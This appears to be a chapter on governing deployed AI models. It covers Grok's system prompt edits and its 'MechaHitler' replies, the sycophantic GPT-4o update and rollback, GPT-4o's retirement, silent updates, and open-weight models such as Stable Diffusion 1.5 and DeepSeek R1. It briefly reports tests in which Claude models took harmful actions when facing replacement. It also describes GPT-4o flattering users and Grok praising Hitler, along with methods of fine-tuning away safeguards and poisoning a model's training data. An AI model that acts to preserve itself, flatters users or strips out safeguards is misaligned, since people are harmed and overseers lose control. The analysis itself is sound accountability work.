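xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. When users asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it named Donald Trump first. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added an instruction that kept Grok from commenting on such cases and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

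The next edit was harder to defend. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that on the weekend of 22 February, users asked Grok, with its reasoning displayed, who spread the most misinformation, and saw an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TechCrunch reproduced the behavior once, according to its article *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025), but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again.

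Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed the change on an employee who had worked at OpenAI and said Musk had not been involved. The reviewers had missed the change, and xAI reversed it when users pointed it out. Babuschkin also cited the visible prompt as proof of the company's openness, although The Decoder notes that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone bypassed the review and made an unauthorized edit directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball salaries and the name of HBO's streaming service.

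The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, with being the first to document the replies that same day. The replies stopped after several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Users noticed them quickly because they were so out of place. If the editor had limited the instruction to questions about South Africa, it could have lasted much longer.

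xAI promised stricter review, a team to monitor Grok around the clock and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can track every change. The published files did not settle what had happened on 14 May. heise online found mostly technical instructions in them and no sign of influence on content. That description is a little too kind, since *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes a line telling Grok that it is "extremely skeptical". But neither report found the South Africa instruction. Its supposed wording comes from Grok, which may have invented it.

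### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later, new lines appeared in the published prompt. One was an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Users soon noticed that Grok had shifted to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

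On 8 July, Grok broke our rule in an extreme way. A user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with what Grok had called anti-white hate, and it answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later blamed a change to other code, saying it had added old instructions to Grok's intended ones. The times below come partly from xAI's statement, reproduced in full in *Groks instructies*, and partly from *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

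| Pacific time | What happened | Did the published prompt show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 July | Grok repeats antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood | No new instructions yet |
| 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | The code change adds the old instructions | No |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the bad replies and starts to investigate | |
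| 8 July | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches Grok's account off | |

xAI said it found three responsible lines by ablation, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human" without repeating what the post said. This explanation is plausible for the worst replies, which came after the code change. An instruction to match the tone of a thread would also help explain why neo-Nazi accounts found Grok so easy to goad.

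The code change doesn't explain everything, because the remarks about Hollywood came before it, and even before the new lines of 6 July. xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July without naming it as a cause. The company may only have been cautious, but its statement gives no test results for that line, so outsiders can't rule it out as a cause. A version that asked for "empirical evidence" was soon back in the prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

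The published record was incomplete too. The programmer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). Another old instruction, to be "extremely skeptical", had been public in May. The GitHub files on 8 July would not have shown a reader that the faulty code was sending Grok either instruction.

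xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". This is true of the change itself, but the weights still determine how a model responds to an instruction to match a thread's tone. OpenAI's specification doesn't let any operator override its rule against praising violent extremism. If training works as intended, a model with a rule like that should refuse to praise Hitler even when its system prompt goes wrong.

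### Deleting the posts

On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account said that xAI was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". It also said the company had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

Grok had accused an X account of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, based on a screenshot of a video that NPR found online from as early as 2021. Removing the posts was worth doing because fewer people would see that accusation. But deletion did not stop Grok from writing similar posts. To prevent more, xAI had to switch off Grok's account and remove the added instructions.

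The deleted posts survived in screenshots and news reports, which affected the next model. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the episode and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". xAI then changed the system prompt to tell the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025).

Deletion also makes the failure harder to study. To find out whether the added instructions were enough to cause the replies, a researcher would need the threads Grok was answering. xAI could simulate those threads when it tested its fix, but outsiders had only what people happened to save. A company should take such posts down and keep private copies, with the full prompt, for anyone who later needs to investigate.

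### Making changes safer

Each of xAI's failures points to a different safeguard. In February, the review process missed an employee's edit, so the software should also run a fixed set of test questions after every edit and alert someone if the answers change. In May, the editor got around the review, so the software should refuse any edit that a second person hasn't approved.

In July, the fault was in code outside the prompt file. xAI says it tests Grok's prompt and tools with a range of simulated X users before it connects a new model. It should also run those tests whenever it changes code that can add text to the model's input.

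Releasing a change in stages would limit the damage from whatever the tests miss. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies an hour and a new prompt makes 1% of them praise Hitler. If the company starts with 1% of its conversations, the prompt will produce about ten such replies in the first hour instead of 1,000. By the formula used for Dana's complaint, there is a 95% chance that at least one will appear among the first 299 replies, which take about 18 minutes, but a person or a classifier has to be checking the replies to catch it.

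A public history of a system prompt lets outsiders see when its wording changed. The *Times* relied on xAI's public history for its test, and Virginia's lawsuit over Grok's images quotes Grok's published instructions. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to have published their system prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed xAI's collection about a year after the company created it, but a listing can't show that the files match what Grok receives.

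Willison recommends that xAI update the published files automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, because updating them by hand had clearly failed. This would help, but it might not have revealed the July instructions, which came from elsewhere in the code. It would be better to record the complete text that reaches the model, remove anything about the user, and publish the remaining instructions.

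The main argument against publishing a system prompt is that people can use it to find ways around its instructions. That may justify withholding a few narrow security instructions, but not an instruction to distrust the media, which users can't exploit in a comparable way and have good reason to know about.

Users also need notice, since few read GitHub. After a failure like the 16-hour one in July, the company should tell people who received answers during that time that the chatbot had been running on the wrong instructions. Someone who asked an ordinary question about politics that morning might not have noticed anything wrong.

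### Behavior that the prompt doesn't explain

Even a complete system prompt leaves out what the model learned in training. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had used other means, such as further training. It may have, but the posts and web pages Grok draws on could also have changed. xAI had not yet started publishing its prompts, so nobody outside the company could check its claim.

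Grok 4, which xAI released in July, provides better evidence. Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Willison (2025, *Grok*) reports that nothing in the system prompt or the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk's opinions. His best guess was that the model looked up Musk's view when asked for its own because it identified itself as xAI's model and Musk as xAI's owner.

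The behavior was inconsistent. Another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. An auditor who used only the second wording could have missed the searches for Musk's views.

xAI largely confirmed Willison's guess on 15 July and added a line to the prompt saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A note in the prompt two days before had said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The new line is on GitHub for anyone to read, but the published prompts can't show whether xAI ever made the other fix. To find out, a tester would have to run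 the model without the new line and see whether it still looks for Musk's opinion.

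## Retraining, rolling back and retiring a model

When Meta decides it was wrong to remove a photograph, it can restore the photograph without affecting any other post. xAI could undo an edit to Grok's system prompt almost as neatly by restoring the old text. A developer that regrets something it trained into a model's weights cannot undo it in isolation, because the same weights produce all of the model's other answers.

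Suppose Nora's company had mistakenly released its first retrained model. That version wrote her speech reliably but failed to refuse 14 out of 100 requests to justify murdering a doctor. The company could go back to the old model, which almost always refused such requests. But the old model wrote speeches against legal abortion only 38 times out of 100, so it would probably refuse Nora's request again.

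### Rollback, further training and replacement

A company with a faulty model could return to an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. It could also train the faulty model further or replace it with a new one.

| Method | Speed | What else changes | What the company must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | About a day or less, if the old version is ready to run | Improvements made since then disappear, and old faults return | The old weights, with the prompt, filters and software that ran with them |
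| Further training | Slower, since someone has to prepare examples, train and test | Possibly answers on unrelated subjects | The current weights, the training examples and the tests |
| Replacement | Slowest, unless a new model is already waiting | Potentially everything, including style | Tests and results from the old model, for comparison |

The effects of further training can spread to other subjects, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed, even though it looks like the most precise option. Compressing the model afterward may also undo part of the correction, as it did with unlearning.

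Replacing a model changes its behavior the most. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of programming requests on several Claude models. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Programmers notice such mistakes quickly because their software stops working. If a new model argues slightly worse for one side of a political dispute, no software breaks, so the company may not find out.

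In an emergency, a company can edit the system prompt at once, roll back as soon as the old version is ready, and then retrain the model without rushing. OpenAI did roughly this in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept updating it under the same name. An update in late April 2025 made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT responded with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

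The update combined several changes, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a developer can score an answer $y$ on several signals $r_i$ and combine them with weights $w_i$:

$$R(y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(y)$$

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. In this invented example, the main signal scores honest criticism at 0.8 and flattery at 0.5, while two new signals both score criticism at 0.5 and flattery at 0.9. If the developer adds one new signal with a weight of 0.25 and leaves 0.75 for the main one, criticism scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.6. If it adds both at 0.25 each, flattery scores higher, at 0.7 to 0.65. A developer that tested the new signals one at a time would have approved both.

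OpenAI identified only one new reward signal, so the real interaction was more complicated than this. But its early assessment was similar. The company thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either account against the training records.

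The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, and later called this "the wrong call".

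The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up, so if it had learned to please users, it would score well on those ratings.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it on Friday. It monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, 28 April, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

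The rollback presumably also withdrew the fresher data, which wasn't clearly part of the problem. It restored a version that OpenAI's staff had already worried might be sycophantic, so the company still had to work on sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would block a release over personality or other behavior, based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when the quantitative results looked good. That last promise is the most useful, because testers' impressions were the only part of the April review that pointed toward the problem.

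### Removing GPT-4o, twice

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, often for work. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional who had treated the model as a business partner called its removal without notice a huge blow. In comments collected separately in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user compared the old model to a close friend and reported crying all morning.

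Many posts objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of them. All 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so they can't show how ChatGPT's users in general felt. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined roughly 57,400 posts and classified about 10% of them under user rights and AI governance, but the full set also came from the movement itself.

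Sam Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, which falls short of that promise. OpenAI explained that its newer models offered more warmth and customization, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates demand if it counts people on free plans, who couldn't choose the model. For a service with 500 million users, 0.1% would still be half a million people.

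OpenAI kept users' old conversations, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that newer models continue them by default. Rui's owner could reread everything Rui had written but get the next reply from a different model.

Some people saw GPT-4o's retirement as a correction. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the campaign to save the model was itself evidence of the problem, because the model catered to people so well that they fought its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly suggests reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

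This probably explains some of the posts, but not the professional who lost a tool that worked. It's also too convenient for the company, because it implies that the more people object to losing a model, the stronger the case for removing it. A model can be bad for some of its users while others have good reasons to miss it. OpenAI could be right to retire GPT-4o and still owe both groups more than two weeks to prepare.

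### Pinned versions and silent updates

Companies that use a model through an API can often request an exact version by name, which is called version pinning. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Some of its older models also have shorter names, called aliases, that point to the most recent version. OpenAI similarly uses the name "chat-latest" for the model in ChatGPT, and its *Changelog* records that the company changed the model behind that name in June, August and October 2026. An auditor who tested "chat-latest" in July can't assume that her results still applied in November.

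Even a pinned version of a model can behave differently if the software around its weights changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked a pinned Claude model the same moral questions in June and again later. One measured tendency halved, a related one stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases. An average of all the answers might have hidden these changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) got opposite results from the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, and concluded that a silent model update was the only plausible explanation. That conclusion is too confident, because new software around unchanged weights could also have caused the difference.

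*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get without corresponding public disclosure. If one happens between Dana's conversation and the employee's test, she can't prove that an earlier version gave the answer, and the company may have fixed the fault without admitting to it. Silent updates also weaken audits, because a developer can publish a good score, change the model the following week and keep advertising the score.

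*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured how large such a change can be. In early October 2025, its researchers ran long test conversations with ChatGPT-5 through the API and compared the results with those published in mid-August by SpiralBench, the project that created the benchmark. In August, the model had shown roughly ten times as much negative behavior, such as sycophancy, as positive behavior, such as pushing back. In October, it showed about ten times as much positive behavior as negative.

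Different teams ran the two tests, which could explain some of the gap. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the other model's complete reversal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI can update the model behind the API name used in these tests without changing the name. The change may well have been an improvement, but anyone relying on the August results would have had badly outdated information about the model.

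A chatbot's answers can change from one day to the next for reasons other than the developer's updates. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score presidential actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The chatbots could search the web, so the news may have caused part of the difference.

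Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI companies on whether their public documents and APIs disclose enough for outsiders to know when a model has changed. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, and seven publish quantitative safety results. But none lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one the company evaluated. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, uses the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't connect them. Six companies also have terms that restrict outside testing or could discourage it. One person did the scoring, though a coauthor checked the evidence.

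Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's files. If the files change, so does the code. By comparing hashes, Dana and the employee could tell whether they had used the same version, though not why the model's behavior had changed.

Companies change their systems constantly, and a public report on every adjustment would make the important ones hard to find. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose different duties for different changes. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a new full evaluation, while measurable drift would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would only require a logged disclosure within a fixed time. This seems about right. A company may need to keep the details of a security filter secret, but it can still publish the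 date it changed the filter.

### Retirement dates and stored weights

Pinning protects a user only until the company retires the version. Notice periods vary widely, as these examples from the two companies' pages show.

| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |
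| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the API | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Dated versions of GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-5 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before publicly released models are retired. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. The dated versions of GPT-4o seem to qualify but got only three months, and OpenAI's schedule gives no reason. Notice periods also don't help when a model is withdrawn overnight, as Fable 5 was on the government's order.

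Requests to a retired model fail, but the company may still have its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, the needs of researchers, and tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. More speculatively, it cites the possibility that models have interests of their own. thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going beyond anything at other AI labs but wanted practical ways to keep old models accessible.

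Storing weights is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, keeping it available after retiring it on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying users can still talk to the model and others can request API access, but the company doesn't promise this for later models.

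Stored weights could be useful in a dispute. A court could order a company to run Dana's question on the version she used, even if the public can no longer access it. The company would also need the rest of her conversation's record, such as the old system prompt.

### A plan for reversing a release

A company should decide before a release what would make it roll the release back, because afterward it will have reasons to wait. Suppose Nora's company grades 1,000 random answers a day, and about 4% of them flatter the user instead of being honest. It could agree to roll back a new version if the daily count reaches 60. If the rate hasn't changed, the count will reach 60 by chance only about once in two years. If the new version doubles the rate to 8%, the count has about a 99% chance of reaching 60 on the first day. The company should also let a few experienced testers stop a release without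 numerical evidence, since they may notice a fault nobody thought to count.

The company needs to keep the previous version ready to run, together with its prompt and filters. OpenAI had the old version of GPT-4o available and still took a day to restore it. The company should keep an archived copy for much longer, with six months as a sensible minimum, by analogy with the time the Digital Services Act gives users to complain about a platform's decision.

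Regression tests check whether a new version has broken something that used to work. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one, and offers a simple measure of drift:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as an answer or a refusal, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of requests. If two versions give different outcomes on 90 out of 1,000 requests, $D$ is 9%. Some of this difference may be chance. Research from 2023 summarized in *A Calibrated Instrument* found that the same version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. The company should therefore run the old version twice to measure this variation before attributing the difference to the new version.

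The measure would have missed the fault in GPT-4o. Both versions would have answered a question about a bad business plan, so $D$ would have shown no change even if one criticized the plan and the other called it brilliant. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends scoring the content as well. The company should run the same tests on the version it plans to restore, because that version may have faults people have forgotten. In Nora's case, the tests would show that a rollback would bring back the unequal refusals, so the company could offer her the speech some other way in the meantime.

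A company should tell users when it rolls back a model, as it should after a faulty prompt edit. OpenAI published two detailed reports about its April update, but someone who had quit a job or skipped meals with ChatGPT's encouragement might never have read them. A short message in the affected conversations would be more likely to reach that person. The company should also tell people who preferred the withdrawn version why it was removed and how to export their conversations.

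Finally, the company should repeat the tests some weeks later, and again whenever it retrains or replaces the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that in the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. The April 2025 rollback ended the emergency in about a day, but the tendency behind it persisted after the rollback and in a new model.

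## Correcting a model whose weights are public

A company can roll back a hosted model because it runs every copy. Once it has published the weights, other people have copies too, and the company can't change or delete those.

Suppose Nora's company publishes the weights of its first retrained model, the one that failed to refuse 14 out of 100 requests to justify murdering a doctor. A week later, the company notices the fault and releases a corrected version. By then, 20,000 people have downloaded the faulty one. Even if 90% of them switch, which would be unusually high, 2,000 will still have the faulty model.

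Some of the 20,000 will also have made new models from it. A law firm that trained it further on contracts has to repeat that training on the corrected version. Someone who compressed it for a laptop has to compress the new version and test it again. A hobbyist may have merged it with another model by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{faulty}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{other}}$$

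If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the faulty model contributes half of each merged weight, but the fault isn't necessarily halved. The merged model might justify the murder as often as before or hardly ever, and testing it is the only way to find out.

Published models spread as people download and modify them. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, counted 57,030 downloads in one month for Perplexity AI's *R1 1776*. It also listed 11 further-trained versions, 12 compressed versions and one merged model. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of copies, because one person can download a model twice or pass it on without using the site.

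### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Stability soon asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face's public discussion thread *Legal issue(s)* shows that the site flagged the rights as disputed, waited for a formal legal request and invited both companies to comment in public. Stability then withdrew its request, so Hugging Face was right not to delete the model at once.

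Stanford researchers later found child sexual abuse images in LAION, a database used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. They also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted "tainted models" withdrawn from distribution. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but described this as a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining.

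The model remained easy to find. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive on the same website, includes a file whose content hash matches Runway's original. flishh offers another copy in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, and DeepInfra, a commercial host, has also listed the model. The day after the removal, dn6 explained in a post that people who had already saved the model could keep using it.

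Removing the model still broke software that loaded it from its old address. But Runway had only retired the model, so Hugging Face had no obvious reason to look for copies. The case therefore doesn't show what a determined host could achieve.

A host that bans a model can use its hash to find identical files, but converting the model or training it further changes the hash. Comfy-Org, for example, also offers a converted version. 404 Media describes a harder case, in which another site, Civitai, deleted models that generate images of real people and users re-uploaded them under names such as "Test model". A moderator reading the page couldn't tell what the models were for.

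The license did not help recall the model either. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license, which forbids uses such as exploiting minors and requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. A licensor could try to enforce those terms against a company that sells access to the model, but it will rarely find out what someone generates at home. Removing the model's page also made the terms harder to find. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the Hugging Face user aki0327 complained that they could not see or accept the license because the page was gone, and another user recommended a copy.

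### DeepSeek R1 in the app and on a private computer

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company's official service puts a separate risk control system around the model. Fortune (2025) reports that the app, when asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, began to type an answer about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and suggested another subject. The risk control system probably deleted the answer after the model had produced it.

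Someone who downloads R1 doesn't get the filter, but the weights have also been trained to censor. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1 30 questions on each of 96 subjects that are sensitive in China. R1 censored every answer on 66 of them. By the same formula as for a clean audit, 30 censored answers on a subject are still consistent with R1 answering up to about 10% of questions on it.

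The researchers also collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock statements favorable to China, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but only 61% in Farsi.

R1's permissive license allows anyone to modify it. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity, an American company, trained the model further on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, but did not disclose the sources of its answers. Perplexity tested the resulting model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 examples graded by people and by other models, and reported that it now answered sensitive questions and reasoned about as well as before.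 Naseh and colleagues' test supports the claim about sensitive questions, since R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 prompts.

R1 1776's answers weren't always right. One wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer most of the censored prompts, then had two OpenAI models compare its answers with R1 1776's and choose the more accurate one in each pair. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of pairs, and o3 did so in 62.5%. These percentages don't measure how many answers were false, because the judge had to choose one even if both were accurate, but they suggest that Perplexity was better at getting the model to answer than at making its answers accurate.

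Compression caused another problem, as it had with unlearning. R1 1776 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, so many people will want to compress it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The form with one byte per weight refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the two-byte form refused.

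A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full version of the model but served the compressed one through its API. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. The fix helped all API users, but anyone who had compressed a private copy had to discover the problem themselves.

It isn't clear how much censorship Perplexity had to remove from the smaller model. DeepSeek had made its own 70-billion-weight version by training a Llama model on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of that version's responses, while Rager and colleagues found that it refused many Chinese political topics. The two teams used different questions and measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

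*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 to argue that post-training does not put a removable filter over a neutral model. It describes R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned. This fits the evidence well, since Perplexity could change R1's political answers without building a new model, but in doing so replaced one company's choices with its own.

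### Removing safeguards

People who are free to retrain a model can also remove protections that nearly everyone wants. Someone could train a model to stop refusing to help with a weapon, or to praise the gunman.

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned in the model card that determined attackers could train them to bypass refusals or cause harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or "revoke access". It also said that companies may need to add their own safeguards, because the weights don't include all the protections around OpenAI's hosted models.

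OpenAI couldn't correct the weights after releasing them, so it first tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It trained gpt-oss-120b for dangerous tasks and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

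This kind of test makes sense for dangerous abilities, which a model may lack even after further training. It makes less sense for values, because almost any capable model can learn to praise a murderer. A company that waited for a model whose values nobody could corrupt through further training would never publish one.

A developer can also try to make safeguards last by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out information related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and were the most resistant models in every test but one. Harmless further training weakened some other safeguards but not this one.

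Those results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks the researchers tried. A filtered model might still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a document. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't repair a model that is already public.

It would not help our rule much, either. A model doesn't need a killer's manifesto to write that a killing was justified, because it can praise the killer in ordinary words.

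People can also add unwanted values to a public model. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 training examples for a small model. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other Chinese topics. Its scores on math and science tests barely fell, so someone could republish a popular model with a new slant and still advertise good results.

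### The case for public weights

Public weights solve several problems Dana had with her hosted chatbot. If she had run the model on her own computer, she could have kept the exact version that called the killings justified, together with the prompt and settings. A skeptical company or court could have checked the hash and repeated the test. The developer could not have quietly changed or retired her copy.

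Keeping an old version is especially valuable when its successor is worse. According to NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, DeepSeek's later version R1-0528 is the most censored Chinese model CAISI has tested. A user who prefers R1 1776 can keep using it instead of switching to that update.

Outsiders can also compare the same model on different services. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its maker's API but answered all 20 through another service. This suggests a filter in the maker's service rather than a refusal learned in training. Sometimes an error message is enough to show where the refusal came from. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that the provider of the newer Kimi K3 blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer them.

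These advantages mostly go to people who run the weights themselves. A company that hosts a public model can change the version or add a filter without telling anyone. Most of the unannounced changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in hosted open-weight models.

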